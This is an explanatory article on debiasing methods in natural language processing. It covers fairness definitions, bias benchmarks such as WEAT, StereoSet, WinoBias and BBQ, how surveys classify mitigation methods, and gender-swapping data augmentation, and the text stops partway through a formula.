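# Debiasing methods in natural language processing: the main families and where each assumes bias sits

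## What does it mean to debias a language model, and where can bias enter?

Debiasing methods aim to make language-processing software treat social groups more evenly, or to keep it from relying on misleading patterns in its training data. They belong to natural language processing (NLP), the field behind machine translation, search, chatbots and automatic moderation. Most NLP systems now use a language model, a program that learns from a very large amount of text which words are likely in which contexts. People wrote that text, so the model learns their assumptions as well as their grammar. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (Sun, Gaut and colleagues, 2019) cites a system that translated "He is a nurse. She is a doctor." into Hungarian, which uses one pronoun for both sexes, and back into English as "She is a nurse. He is a doctor."

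Researchers have tried to correct bias at nearly every stage of building a language model. Some change the training text. Others edit the vectors that represent words, train the model against an adversary, constrain its predictions, alter selected parts of the trained network, or steer it with human preferences and written instructions. Each method assumes that bias sits in a particular place, and correcting it there may leave it untouched elsewhere. A model described as "debiased" may therefore still be biased. *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues, 2024) applies the word to the result of any mitigation technique, effective or not, because earlier papers used it that way.

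### From a body of text to a decision

People make choices at each of the steps a model goes through to reach its answers. One example is coreference resolution, the task of working out which noun a pronoun refers to. In the sentence "The physician hired the secretary because she was overwhelmed with clients", the context suggests that "she" is the physician.

The chain starts with a corpus, a collection of text such as OntoNotes 5.0, which many coreference systems were trained on. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, found that over 80% of the entities mentioned with a gendered pronoun in OntoNotes are male, and that male mentions are more than twice as likely as female ones to contain a job title.

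The labels come next. These are the correct answers, such as which noun each pronoun refers to or whether a post counts as hate speech, and human annotators supply them. A large language model mostly doesn't need human labels in its first round of training, because software hides a word or cuts the text short and uses the missing word as the answer. Developers do use human labels when they fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller dataset for a particular job.

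Software cannot calculate with words, so it turns each one into a list of numbers called a representation, or embedding. Princeton CITP's *Language necessarily contains human biases* describes a typical scheme in which each word becomes a point in a 300-dimensional space, and words with similar meanings are near one another. A word's position depends on which words appear near it in the training text. If "nurse" appears near "she" more often than near "he", the point for "nurse" tends to move closer to "she". Newer models compute a separate embedding for each word in each sentence, and can produce one for the whole sentence. Developers often use embeddings or entire models that someone else has made, without access to the text they were trained on.

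Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions fit the labels. Given a new sentence, the finished model scores the possible answers and usually outputs the highest-scoring one. Finally, someone uses the system, perhaps on text by people quite unlike those who wrote the corpus, and perhaps for a task such as sorting job applications, where a skewed answer can lose someone an interview.

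### Social bias and dataset bias

The literature uses "bias" in two senses. One is social bias, which Gallegos and colleagues define as "disparate treatment or outcomes between social groups" that arises from historical and structural inequalities of power. The trait that defines the group, such as gender, race or religion, is called a protected attribute. The resulting harm is representational when a system stereotypes or demeans a group or works less well for its members, and allocational when, for example, a résumé filter denies them jobs.

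They also give a general formula for fairness between groups. Choose a statistic M, such as accuracy or the rate of false alarms, and require that for any two groups G and G′

|M(G) − M(G′)| ≤ ε

where ε is a small tolerance. The formula is easy to state because it leaves the hard part open. Equal accuracy and equal false-alarm rates are different demands, and Gallegos and colleagues call the choice of M subjective and dependent on context.

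Dataset bias, also known as a shortcut, need not be about people. Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. *Predictive Biases in Natural Language Processing Models* (Shah, Schwartz and Hovy, 2019) mentions that annotators writing contradictions for such a dataset may habitually add "not". A model can then score well by detecting "not", without comparing the two sentences. Hardly anyone would defend that behaviour, since the model is failing to do the task.

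The physician sentence combines both senses. The pronoun's gender is irrelevant to the answer, but a system can use it as a shortcut and link "she" to the secretary, which is both a mistake and a stereotype. In other cases, a system can be biased in one sense but not the other. A program that guesses people's gender from their jobs, for example, may be following a real regularity. In 2017, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan concluded in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* that text contains "accurate imprints of our historic biases". One of the findings behind that conclusion, reported by Sun and colleagues, is that the larger the share of women in an American occupation, the more strongly its word vector associates with women. Better data would not remove such an association. People who object to it are making a claim about how a system ought to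 treat people, which requires some standard beyond accuracy.

### What would an unbiased answer be?

Bias amplification occurs when a model's predictions are more skewed between groups than its training data. Suppose a training set contains 100 sentences about secretaries, 80 of them about women, and the trained model predicts "woman" for 90 of 100 similar sentences. Sun and colleagues use the same proportions to illustrate the effect.

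Shah and colleagues offer two ways to describe what has gone wrong. An outcome disparity exists when the model's predictions, taken together, have a different distribution from the one they ought to have. Write Y for the true outcome, Ŷ for the predicted one, A for the human attribute, Q for a distribution that someone has observed and P for an ideal one. With ≁ for "is not similar to", the definition is

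Q(Ŷ | A) ≁ P(Y | A)

An error disparity exists when the model makes larger errors for some people than for others. With the error ε = |Y − Ŷ|, and i and j standing for two values of the attribute,

Q(ε | A = i) ≁ Q(ε | A = j)

If either disparity is present, the model has what Shah and colleagues call predictive bias. They define it for a model in a given application, so the same model can be biased in one use but not in another.

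The secretary example shows how the two differ. If the 100 new sentences also concern 80 women and 20 men, at least 10 of the model's 90 predictions of "woman" must be wrong, so it misclassifies at least half the men but at most 12.5% of the women. Correcting the number of "woman" predictions would not necessarily remove this disparity. A program that ignored the sentences and output "woman" at random 80% of the time would produce about 80 such predictions, matching the training data, but would still misclassify around 80% of the men and 20% of the women.

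The outcome disparity depends on P, and the data do not determine P. It could reflect equal numbers of women and men, the proportions in the training data, or those in the labour market, where women make up 95% of secretaries according to the US statistics that Zhao and colleagues used. Shah and colleagues suggest measuring the gap as 2(log p − log p̂), where p is the ideal probability and p̂ the model's. The results below apply this measure to the share of women among the predicted secretaries, using natural logarithms.

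| Norm | Ideal "woman" predictions in 100 | The model's 90 is | Log-ratio measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50 | 40 too many | −1.18 |
| Training data | 80 | 10 too many | −0.24 |
| US labour statistics | 95 | 5 too few | +0.11 |

On the last line the model underpredicts women, so a "correction" would push it further towards the stereotype. All three numbers are also arguably irrelevant, because the model should perhaps decline to guess when a sentence gives no clue to the secretary's gender.

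Shah and colleagues leave the choice of ideal distribution to the researcher and admit that it may be hard. The actual distribution in a population may be unknown, or known but widely thought undesirable, as with the share of women in computer science. People may also disagree on moral grounds. In that case, Shah and colleagues propose agreeing on a direction, such as more even use of pronouns for computer scientists, without setting a final figure. This compromise is workable for a single project, but it doesn't specify when a method has gone far enough.

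Many papers don't address what it means to debias a model. Blodgett and colleagues, in *Language (Technology) is Power* (2020), surveyed 146 papers on bias in NLP and found their motivations "often vague, inconsistent, and lacking in normative reasoning". They also found that the techniques for measuring or reducing bias fitted those motivations poorly. Gallegos and colleagues likewise object that researchers often fail to specify who is harmed and why the behaviour is harmful. A paper may assume that a model's output should not depend on any social group in the input, without defending that as a value.

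The omission matters in practice because the harm one has in mind largely determines the norm. Someone worried that software reinforces the image of the secretary as a woman will lean towards 50. Someone who objects that machines exaggerate the patterns people give them will accept 80. A male secretary whom the system keeps misidentifying has reason to care about error rates, and might be no better off under either number. A method that doesn't state its norm still has one, usually implicit in its training objective or its test.

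### Four origins

Shah and colleagues trace the two disparities to four origins along the chain from corpus to prediction: label bias, selection bias, overamplification and semantic bias.

Label bias means that errors in the labels correlate with a human attribute. In symbols, Q(Yₛ | Aₛ) ≁ P(Yₛ | Aₛ), where the subscript s marks the source data, on which the model trains. In hate speech detection, for example, annotators made more mistakes on posts by Black writers because they did not allow for the writers' background and ways of speaking, and a model that reproduced those labels perfectly would reproduce the mistakes.

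Selection bias arises when the people who produced the training data differ from the people the model will be used on, written Q(Aₛ) ≁ P(Aₜ), where t denotes the target population. It can occur even when all the labels are correct. The standard example is the "Wall Street Journal effect". Developers traditionally trained grammatical analysers on articles from that newspaper. Middle-aged white men wrote most of those articles, so the resulting tools are most accurate on their language.

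Overamplification can occur even when data and labels are sound. The model enlarges a small difference between groups, so that Q(Ŷₛ | Aₛ) ≁ Q(Yₛ | Aₛ), although the training distribution on the right matches the ideal. *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) studied a system that describes what is happening in photographs. Women made up about two-thirds of the people cooking in its training images and 84% of those in its predictions. Part of the reason, as Zhao and colleagues point out, is that a two-way classifier trained only for accuracy on imbalanced data can learn to give the majority answer every time. Applied to the secretaries, that strategy would label all 100 as women and be right in 80 cases without having learned anything about individual sentences.

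Semantic bias is found in the embeddings. Texts mention male doctors and female nurses more often than female doctors and male nurses, and the vectors for those words carry the association into any system built on them. Shah and colleagues list semantic bias separately because it comes from a skew in the contexts in which words appear, regardless of who wrote the texts, and because developers commonly reuse embeddings when they can't access the original text.

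The scheme separates origins of bias that can be hard to tell apart in practice. The prediction of 90 women in 100 could come from overamplification alone. But the output might look the same if the corpus relied heavily on old office novels, annotators wrote "woman" whenever a sentence was unclear, and the word vectors already placed "secretary" near "she". Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the origins compound, and they warn that balancing a dataset for one attribute can unbalance another. For example, if a researcher balances the age groups in a collection of reviews and the smaller group writes more positive ones, the balanced set links age to positive opinion more strongly than before. Models meant to tell post-traumatic stress from depression in social media posts mainly picked up the users' age and gender.

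Shah and colleagues complain that much of the field treats the symptoms of bias rather than its origins. The criticism is fair, but a developer who has only a finished model cannot go back and recruit different annotators, and may have to work on symptoms. This is one reason surveys often group methods by the stage at which they intervene.

### The tests

When researchers report that a method reduced bias, they usually mean that a score improved on one of a handful of tests. Each test relies on a norm for what counts as unbiased. Intrinsic tests measure a model's representations or word probabilities, while extrinsic tests measure its performance on a task. Scores on the two kinds are often only weakly correlated.

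The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which Caliskan and colleagues introduced, adapts a psychological test of unconscious attitudes to word vectors. It takes two sets of target words, such as European American and African American first names, and two sets of attribute words, such as pleasant and unpleasant ones. For each name w it computes

s(w, A, B) = mean cos(w, a) − mean cos(w, b)

where a runs over the pleasant words in A, b over the unpleasant words in B, and the cosine measures how nearly two vectors point the same way. The effect size is the difference between the average s of the two groups of names, divided by the standard deviation over all the names. Zero is the norm. The Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT) does the same for models that represent sentences, by putting the words into bland frames such as "This is Katie." May, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On Measuring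 Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, introduced it and found an effect of 1.41 for the name test on an older set of word vectors. For BERT, an influential Google language model of 2018, the figures were −0.11 on single words and 0.05 on sentences. They refused to conclude that BERT was free of the bias. Both tests can detect an association, they argued, but a null result does not establish that none exists, and cosine may be a poor measure of similarity in newer models.

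*StereoSet* (Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy, 2020) uses word probabilities to measure bias on 16,995 items about gender, profession, race and religion. Each item has a stereotyped, an anti-stereotyped and an irrelevant option. For "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys", these are "soft", "determined" and "fish". The stereotype score (ss) is the percentage of items on which the model rates the stereotype as likelier than the anti-stereotype, and 50 is ideal. A model that chose at random would also score 50, so a language modelling score (lms) measures how often the model ranks a sensible option above the irrelevant one. The combined score, icat = lms × min(ss, 100 − ss) / 50, is highest when lms is high and ss is near 50. With lms at 90 and ss at 60, icat is 72. A model can average 50 by favouring stereotypes about some groups and reversing them for others. StereoSet also doesn't show which part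 of a model produces the preference, a limit that *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) takes as its starting point.

CrowS-Pairs also has an ideal score of 50% but is built differently. For *CrowS-Pairs*, Nangia, Vania and colleagues (2020) had American crowdworkers write 1,508 pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they mention, covering nine kinds of bias, including age, disability and nationality. The scoring hides the shared words one at a time and adds up how well the model predicts them given the words that identify the group, so a name like "John" gains no advantage from being common. BERT favoured the more stereotyped sentence in 60.5% of pairs, RoBERTa in 64.1% and ALBERT in 67.0%. When Nangia and colleagues asked annotators to check samples from both datasets, 80% of the CrowS-Pairs items passed, against 62% for StereoSet. Even a 20% failure rate adds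 a lot of noise to a test on which methods may differ by a few points. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) adds that short, isolated sentences cannot capture bias that depends on context.

WinoBias is an extrinsic test made up of 3,160 sentences like the one about the physician, built around 40 occupations. US labour statistics are used only to determine which pairings of job and pronoun count as stereotyped. To pass, a coreference system must be as accurate on the sentences that go against the stereotype as on those that follow it. Zhao and colleagues tested three systems with quite different designs. All three did better on the stereotyped sentences, by an average of 21.1 points of F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines how many links a system finds with how many of its links are right. Zhao and colleagues note that passing does not show that a system is free of gender bias.

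The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ) tests, among other things, whether a model declines to guess when the text doesn't give the answer. Parrish, Chen and colleagues (2021) wrote templates that expand into 58,492 multiple-choice questions, each aimed at a documented stereotype. In one, a girl and a boy stay behind after a maths class to talk to the teacher, and the question is who is bad at maths. The text doesn't say, so the right answer is "unknown". A longer version adds that the boy found the class too easy and the girl was afraid of failing, which makes one of the two the correct answer. In some questions the added facts fit the stereotype, and in others they contradict it. A model that always answered "unknown" would get every short version right and every long one wrong, so accuracy on both matters. Researchers report both, often with bias scores that run from −100 to +100,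 where zero is ideal. The models of 2021 frequently chose the stereotyped person when they should have answered "unknown". On the longer versions, they were up to 3.4 percentage points more accurate overall when the correct answer matched the stereotype, and for most of them the gap passed 5 points on questions about gender. BBQ remains in use, for example in *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026), which reports the two accuracies side by side.

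## How do surveys group debiasing methods?

Surveys of debiasing cover many of the same methods but group them differently. Projection, for example, removes the gender direction from a word's vector. Sun and colleagues classify it as a way of manipulating data. Gallegos and colleagues call it pre-processing, while Li, Du and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Fairness in Large Language Models*, call it post-processing. These classifications differ because the surveys sort by different properties and sometimes use the same word for different stages of a model's lifecycle.

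### What the method changes

Sun and colleagues wrote in 2019, when a typical system combined ready-made word vectors with a separate model trained for one task. Their main division reflects that design. Data manipulation alters the training text or its representations, and algorithm adjustment alters the way the model makes predictions. A separate division concerns cost. Retraining methods require the developer to train the model again, whereas inference methods patch an existing model and don't need the original training set. The survey deals only with gender bias and classifies seven methods:

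| Method | What it does | What it changes | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data augmentation by gender swapping | Adds copies of sentences with the gendered words exchanged | Data | Retraining |
| Gender tagging | Marks each sentence with the speaker's gender | Data | Retraining |
| Bias fine-tuning | Trains first on a less biased dataset for a related task | Data | Retraining |
| Hard debiasing | Removes the gender direction from the vectors of neutral words | Data | Inference |
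| Learning gender-neutral embeddings | Trains new vectors that confine gender to certain dimensions | Data | Retraining |
| Constraining predictions | Limits the ratio of men to women in the output | Algorithm | Inference |
| Adjusting the adversarial discriminator | Trains the model so that a second network cannot identify gender | Algorithm | Retraining |

All four combinations occur, so what a method changes doesn't determine whether it needs retraining. Hard debiasing, a projection method, is the only data manipulation method in the list classed as inference. The label fits the vectors, which don't have to be relearned, but a task model already trained on the old vectors may well need retraining before it can use the edited ones.

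The retraining column matters most to developers who have a limited budget or are using somebody else's model. Sun and colleagues observe that retraining tends to address bias early, sometimes at its source, but can take a lot of time and computing power. Developers who don't have the training data can only use inference methods.

### When the method acts

Gallegos and colleagues sort methods into four stages of intervention, which they divide into thirteen kinds of technique. Pre-processing changes the model's inputs, either training data or prompts, and does not itself alter the model's parameters. In-training methods do alter them, for example by adding a penalty for unequal treatment, an adversary, or rewards based on human preferences. Intra-processing changes how a trained model behaves in use, for example by adjusting the probability of each next word. Post-processing rewrites the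 finished text.

The grouping is meant to sort methods by the access a practitioner has, and it does this well for the later stages. Anyone who can read a model's output can rewrite it, so post-processing suits commercial systems whose owners share only the output. Intra-processing requires access to the model itself, and in-training methods also require the means to train it.

Pre-processing is a less coherent category from this point of view. Any user can add a request for fairness to a prompt, but rebalancing a training set only helps someone who can train a model on it. Gallegos and colleagues group the two because neither changes the model's parameters without further training. *Multi-Persona Thinking for Bias Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites their scheme but moves prompting to the inference stage, alongside methods that alter word probabilities. For a chatbot, this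 placement is arguably more natural, since the model is already trained when the user types a prompt.

The surveys also use similar terms for different methods. Gallegos and colleagues discuss prompts under the heading "instruction tuning", while Li and colleagues use "instruction fine-tuning" to mean training a model further on tasks phrased as instructions. A reader who matches the two headings could be comparing an extra sentence in a prompt with a full round of training.

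### What kind of model it is for

Li and colleagues object that Gallegos and colleagues treat all large language models alike. They instead begin by dividing models into medium-sized ones, which developers fine-tune for each task, and large ones, which people mainly steer with prompts. Most of the medium-sized models, such as BERT, have fewer than a billion parameters. They also count GPT-2, with 1.5 billion, and T5, with 3 billion, as medium-sized because people mainly used them by fine-tuning. They acknowledge that a model's size doesn't always match how people use it.

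One survey divides debiasing methods for medium-sized models into intrinsic and extrinsic. Intrinsic debiasing changes a model's representations before the model is applied to a particular task, and the survey subdivides it into pre-processing, in-processing and post-processing. Extrinsic debiasing aims for consistent results in one task, such as translation, and is either data-centric or model-centric. For large models, the survey uses only two categories, instruction fine-tuning (which includes preference training) and prompt engineering. It uses fewer categories here because fine-tuning a very large model is expensive and companies often withhold its representations.

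The intrinsic–extrinsic division is useful because it roughly matches the two kinds of test. A lab releasing a general-purpose model for others to adapt has reason to consider intrinsic methods, while someone running a translation service can start with extrinsic methods and measure bias in the translations.

The division by model size has become less reliable. In *Debias It Yourself*, Raj, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model by training a comparatively small set of added parameters. Because techniques of this kind need less computing power, training is now an option for many models that Li and colleagues would associate with prompting. Li and colleagues' point about access still holds for closed models of any size.

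### Prompting or training

Researchers who compare methods experimentally tend to use broader groups. *BiasFreeBench* (Xu, He et al., 2025) compares four prompting-based methods with four training-based ones. In the prompting methods, the model receives a warning about bias, reviews its first answer, rewrites the user's prompt, or reasons step by step. Three of the training methods fine-tune the model, one on unbiased answers and two with different forms of preference training. The fourth, called a task vector, trains a copy of the model to be biased and subtracts the resulting weight changes from the original model.

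This grouping reflects a decision developers face, whether to change the request or the model. A single group can include methods from different stages. In the scheme of Gallegos and colleagues, rewriting the prompt would count as pre-processing, and rewriting the first answer would probably count as post-processing. The task vector is also hard to classify. Its final step is arithmetic on trained parameters, and Xu and colleagues call it a "post-editing method", but they file it under training, presumably because someone has to train the biased copy first.

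Raj and colleagues group debiasing methods in two ways in the same paper. Their review of earlier work has four families: representation-level methods edit embeddings, data-centric methods alter the training examples, inference-time methods prompt or correct the model in use, and alignment-based methods train on human or model preferences. For their experiments, they sort eleven existing methods into prompt-based (two), training-based (six) and inference-based (three). Prompting therefore belongs to the inference family in the review but is a separate family in the experiments. This doesn't undermine the experiments, but a claim such as "inference-time methods work best" would mean something different under each grouping.

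*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) disagrees with Raj and colleagues more directly. It divides methods into training-process and post-processing methods, and places a method by Wang and Demberg under post-processing. Raj and colleagues list the same method as training-based. Their label seems better because the method uses several debiasing losses, which are penalties that a model learns to reduce, unless "post-processing" is meant to cover everything after a model's first round of training.

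### Where the bias came from

Shah and colleagues group remedies by the four origins of bias. For label bias, they suggest weighting annotators by reliability, using their disagreements during training, or retraining the annotators. For selection bias, developers can resample or reweight the data to match the people the model will be used on. For overamplification, they can give biased examples less weight or balance them with synthetic ones. For semantic bias, they can adjust the embeddings. Shah and colleagues discuss documentation separately. Recording who wrote and labelled a dataset can help later users trace where bias came from, though it doesn't reduce the bias.

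They turn the scheme into a procedure. The developer specifies the target population and the ideal distribution, checks for an outcome or error disparity, looks for its origin, and chooses a remedy for that origin. This makes the scheme the most useful of the group for diagnosis. It is also the most demanding, because finding an origin takes evidence about a particular dataset and model, whereas a description of a method usually shows when the method acts.

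Even then, a remedy may address more than one origin of bias. Shah and colleagues list training guided by annotators' disagreements under label bias, but say it might also help prevent overamplification. They mention gender swapping under selection bias, reasoning that the added sentences make the training sample more representative of both genders, and again under overamplification, since the balanced examples leave the model less of a difference to exaggerate.

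Shah and colleagues' placement of gender swapping under selection bias fits poorly with their own definition, which says that selection bias concerns the people who produce the data. Swapping "he" for "she" in a newspaper article changes the person described but not the person who wrote it. Semantic bias looks at least as suitable, since the swap changes the contexts in which words appear. Shah and colleagues do not list gender swapping there, although they say that the techniques listed under the other origins can also be used when fitting embeddings.

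Adversarial training appears under selection bias because it can force a model to ignore misleading signals of an author's age, gender or other traits. This changes how the model uses the sample, which remains as unrepresentative as before.

### The same method in different places

The table below compares the four surveys. A dash means that the survey has no separate category for the method.

| Method | Sun and colleagues | Shah and colleagues | Gallegos and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
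|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender swapping | Data manipulation; retraining | Selection bias and overamplification | Pre-processing | Intrinsic pre-processing; also extrinsic, data-centric |
| Projection | Data manipulation; inference | Semantic bias | Pre-processing; also used in two later stages | Intrinsic post-processing; some versions elsewhere |
| Adversarial training | Algorithm adjustment; retraining | Selection bias | In-training | Extrinsic, model-centric |
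| Adapters (small trainable modules added to a frozen model) | — | — | In-training or intra-processing | Intrinsic post-processing |
| Adjusting a teacher model's predictions before a smaller model learns from them | — | — | Pre-processing | Intrinsic in-processing |
| ADEPT (a trainable prompt) | — | — | Pre-processing and in-training | Intrinsic post-processing |
| PowerTransformer (a rewriting program) | — | — | Post-processing | Intrinsic pre-processing |
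| Written prompts | — | — | Pre-processing | Prompt engineering for large models |

Some of these different labels are compatible. Adversarial training can be an algorithm adjustment, require retraining and act during training, all at once. "Selection bias" describes the problem adversarial training is supposed to solve, so it doesn't contradict the other labels.

The classification of projection as both pre-processing and post-processing is more confusing. It arises partly because developers often fine-tune a model after its initial training, and projection often takes place between these two stages. Gallegos and colleagues call it pre-processing because it can debias the embeddings before fine-tuning. Li and colleagues define post-processing as freezing the pre-trained model and debiasing the representations it produces. They count these representations as output, while Gallegos and colleagues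 use "output" in this context only for generated text.

PowerTransformer moves in the opposite direction between the surveys because it has two possible uses. The program rewrites sentences to give the people in them more power or agency, for example by changing "Mey daydreams of being a doctor" to "Mey pursues her dream to be a doctor". The same rewriting could clean a training corpus or correct text that a model has just written. Li and colleagues classify the program by the first use, and Gallegos and colleagues by the second.

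Surveys place ADEPT under all three labels. It puts a sequence of trainable numbers in front of the model's input and keeps the original parameters frozen. Gallegos and colleagues include it in pre-processing because the input changes, and they also list its training objective under in-training methods. Li and colleagues call it post-processing because it does not change the pre-trained model. Each description is accurate, but a developer who searched only one category might miss the method, and a count of techniques per stage could include it twice.

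Li and colleagues also separate closely related methods. They place OSCaR, which makes concepts such as gender and occupation independent in the vector space, under in-processing. They place Iterative Null-space Projection (INLP), which repeatedly removes the directions that a classifier uses to predict a protected attribute, under extrinsic debiasing, and a later method that adapts INLP to more complex classifiers under intrinsic post-processing. Gallegos and colleagues group all three as projection methods, but projection also appears in their other stages, once as a penalty during training and once as an operation on each new word that the model generates. A reader who wants to know whether projection works has to collect evidence from several parts of either survey.

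### Stage of intervention and origin of bias

A deeper confusion arises because a method need not act at the stage where the bias arose. For example, if hate speech labels are less accurate for Black writers, a developer could correct those labels, give the doubtful examples less weight, train the model with an adversary that discourages it from relying on dialect, or raise the score a post must reach before the finished system flags it. These interventions act at different points, but they all respond to bias that came from the labels.

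The same method can also address different problems. Gender swapping always changes the training examples, but a developer might use it because the corpus mentions few women, because the model exaggerates a small difference, or because the text links women to particular jobs. Knowing the stage at which a method is applied therefore isn't enough to tell which problem it is meant to solve.

This matters when readers take a label like "pre-processing" as a claim about what causes the bias. Projection removes certain information from vectors after a model has learned them, but leaves the stereotypes in the training text. If the developer trained new vectors on the same text, the association between "nurse" and "she" would probably come back. That may be acceptable for someone who only needs the current vectors, but not for someone who plans to retrain the system every month.

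Gallegos and colleagues and Li and colleagues recognise the distinction at least in the structure of their surveys, which discuss the sources of bias separately from the methods. Li and colleagues give almost the same four sources as Shah and colleagues. Gallegos and colleagues instead group sources by stage of a system's development and use, from training data through the model to evaluation and deployment.

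None of the four stages of intervention that Gallegos and colleagues describe corresponds directly to evaluation or deployment. If a benchmark leaves out many of the people who will use a system, developers may spend their effort improving the system for everyone else. A company may also use a model in a setting it wasn't designed for, such as making decisions without the human reviewer its developers expected. Unfairness could arise in these ways without any change to the model, and the remedy might be a better benchmark or a human reviewer. Gallegos and colleagues acknowledge that they organised their scheme around technical implementation rather than the harms people suffer or the circumstances in which people use the software.

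## What if the bias lies in the training examples?

Methods that edit the training data assume that a model reproduces the statistics of its examples, and that changing the examples will therefore change the model. If 80 training sentences are about female secretaries and 20 are about male ones, for example, training rewards the model for favouring "woman".

The best-known method of this kind is counterfactual data augmentation (CDA), which adds gender-swapped copies of sentences to the training data. The 80 sentences about female secretaries gain 80 male counterparts and the 20 about men gain 20 female ones, which makes 100 of each. The rest of each sentence stays the same, so the model can still learn what secretaries do. *De-amplifying Bias from Differential Privacy in Language Model Fine-tuning* (2024) gives the equivalent result for doctors, with "she" referring to a doctor exactly as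 often as "he" does in the augmented data.

CDA produces an even gender split whether the original was 80 to 20, 95 to 5 or 20 to 80, so a developer who preferred the proportions in the labour market would need a different method. Equal shares are easy to defend in coreference resolution, because the gender of the pronoun in the sentence about the overwhelmed physician has no bearing on the answer, but harder to defend for a system that people ask about the actual workforce.

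### Swapping gender in a coreference corpus

Zhao and colleagues used gender swapping to retrain the coreference systems that had failed their WinoBias test. They first replaced names in the OntoNotes corpus with placeholders, because a swap that ignored names would turn "John went to his house" into "John went to her house". With a placeholder, the swapped sentence is "E1 went to her house".

To build a list of gender swaps, Zhao and colleagues had crowdworkers mark phrases from part of the corpus as male, female or neither, and rewrite the gendered ones for the other gender. They compared the originals with the rewrites to extract rules such as "she" to "he" and "mother" to "father". "Her" can become either "him" or "his", so they used its part of speech to decide. They applied the rules throughout the corpus and trained on the original and swapped versions together.

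The table gives F1 scores on the WinoBias test set for the only neural system of the three. The treated version combines placeholders and swapping with word vectors that other researchers had already debiased. Some WinoBias sentences require knowledge of the world, while in others the grammar also determines the answer, as in "The secretary called the physician and thanked her", where "her" cannot refer to the secretary.

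| Sentences | Training | Stereotyped | Anti-stereotyped | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Require world knowledge | Original | 74.9 | 47.7 | 27.2 |
| Require world knowledge | Treated | 62.4 | 60.3 | 2.1 |
| Grammar settles the answer | Original | 88.6 | 77.3 | 11.3 |
| Grammar settles the answer | Treated | 78.4 | 78.0 | 0.4 |

The treated system passes Zhao and colleagues' criterion, and its score on ordinary OntoNotes text fell only from 67.2 to 66.5. But the gap between stereotyped sentences and the rest closed differently for the two kinds of test sentence. On sentences that require world knowledge, the system lost about as much on the stereotyped half as it gained on the other. On sentences where grammar settles the answer, it lost ten points on the stereotyped half and gained less than one on the other. The old system had apparently been relying on gender, and the new one did not fully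 replace it with grammar.

On the development set, a separate half of WinoBias, the gap for sentences that require world knowledge began at 26.6 points. Placeholders alone reduced it to 21.3, and adding the swapped copies reduced it to 5.9. Debiased word vectors with placeholders but no swapping left a gap of 7.9, and all the measures together left 1.1. The bias evidently came partly from the training examples and partly from the ready-made vectors, which editing OntoNotes could not change. The rule-based system did not learn from examples, so it could not be retrained, and it kept a gap of 34.5 points on the test set.

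### What to do about names

*Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (2018), which proposed CDA under that name, describes a more careful version of swapping that leaves a gendered word unchanged if it refers to someone with a name, so that Queen Elizabeth doesn't become a king. This version cut the measured bias of a neural coreference system by 66%, or by 83% when combined with debiased word vectors. Accuracy changed by no more than 0.2 points either way.

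*It's All in the Name* (Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues, 2019) points out that skipping named people can reinforce the association the method was meant to remove. Suppose a text introduces Tom and then calls him a powerful executive. The program leaves "he" unchanged because it refers to Tom, but still adds the copy to the corpus, so the corpus now links "he" with "executive" twice.

Their remedy is to swap the names too. They took the 2,500 most frequent names of each gender from US Social Security records and paired them by how common they were and how strongly they leaned towards one gender. Pairing by frequency alone could match Taylor, which both sexes use, with John. Pairing by gender alone could match James with the much rarer Sybil, which would then appear almost entirely in text written about men called James and carry the same male associations. A standard matching algorithm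 finds the set of pairs with the smallest total distance on the two properties. A program that recognises names prevents the method from swapping "rose" the flower or "mark" the verb.

Hall Maudslay and colleagues also objected to duplicating the text. In a doubled corpus, almost every word occurs an even number of times, which never happens in natural writing, and training takes longer. Their alternative, counterfactual data substitution, swaps the gendered words in each document with probability one half and adds no copies. If each of the 100 secretary sentences were its own document, the method would yield 50 women and 50 men on average, though a single run would typically be off by about five. Swapping whole documents keeps a person's gender consistent across sentences.

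"It's All in the Name" tested word vectors trained on Gigaword, a newswire corpus, and on Wikipedia, using three WEAT tests of gender stereotypes for each. The average effect size was about 1.60 for the untreated vectors, 1.39 for the best variants without name swapping, and 0.95 for substitution with name swapping. The same word swaps evidently remove different amounts of bias from different corpora. On the test of whether the vectors associate maths with men and art with women, the effect disappeared in Gigaword (from 1.32 to −0.19) but only fell from 1.64 to 1.05 in Wikipedia.

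They also looked for gender associations between words that aren't explicitly gendered. They used an algorithm to group the new vectors of the 1,000 words that leaned most strongly towards one gender before debiasing. With substitution and name swapping, the groups matched the old gender division 58% less closely on Gigaword and 39% less closely on Wikipedia. However, a classifier could still recover the words' original gender leaning on Wikipedia 88.9% of the time.

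Later work supports swapping names over hiding them. *Counter-GAP* (2023) compared the two on coreference systems trained on OntoNotes and found that both reduced gender bias, but name swapping reduced it more. A likely reason is that real text contains names, an objection raised in *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation* (2023). A system trained on "E1" and "E2" will still have to process names like John and Mary when people use it, and it will retain any associations it has with them.

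### Languages with grammatical gender

In English, swapping a handful of pronouns and nouns usually leaves a grammatical sentence. In Spanish, making "el ingeniero experto" (the skilled engineer) feminine changes all three words, giving "la ingeniera experta". Other languages require different changes. Hebrew, for example, marks gender on verbs, which Spanish doesn't do.

Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology*, built a swapping program with four steps. It analyses the grammar of the sentence, changes the gender of one noun that denotes a person, works out which other words must change to agree with it, and then produces the new word forms. The third step is the hard one. Let T be the tree of grammatical links in the sentence, p the parts of speech, and m the grammatical tags of the words,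 such as "masculine singular". The program gives each possible set of tags a probability

Pr(m | T, p) ∝ ∏ φᵢ(mᵢ) · ψ(mᵢ, mⱼ | pᵢ, pⱼ, ℓ)

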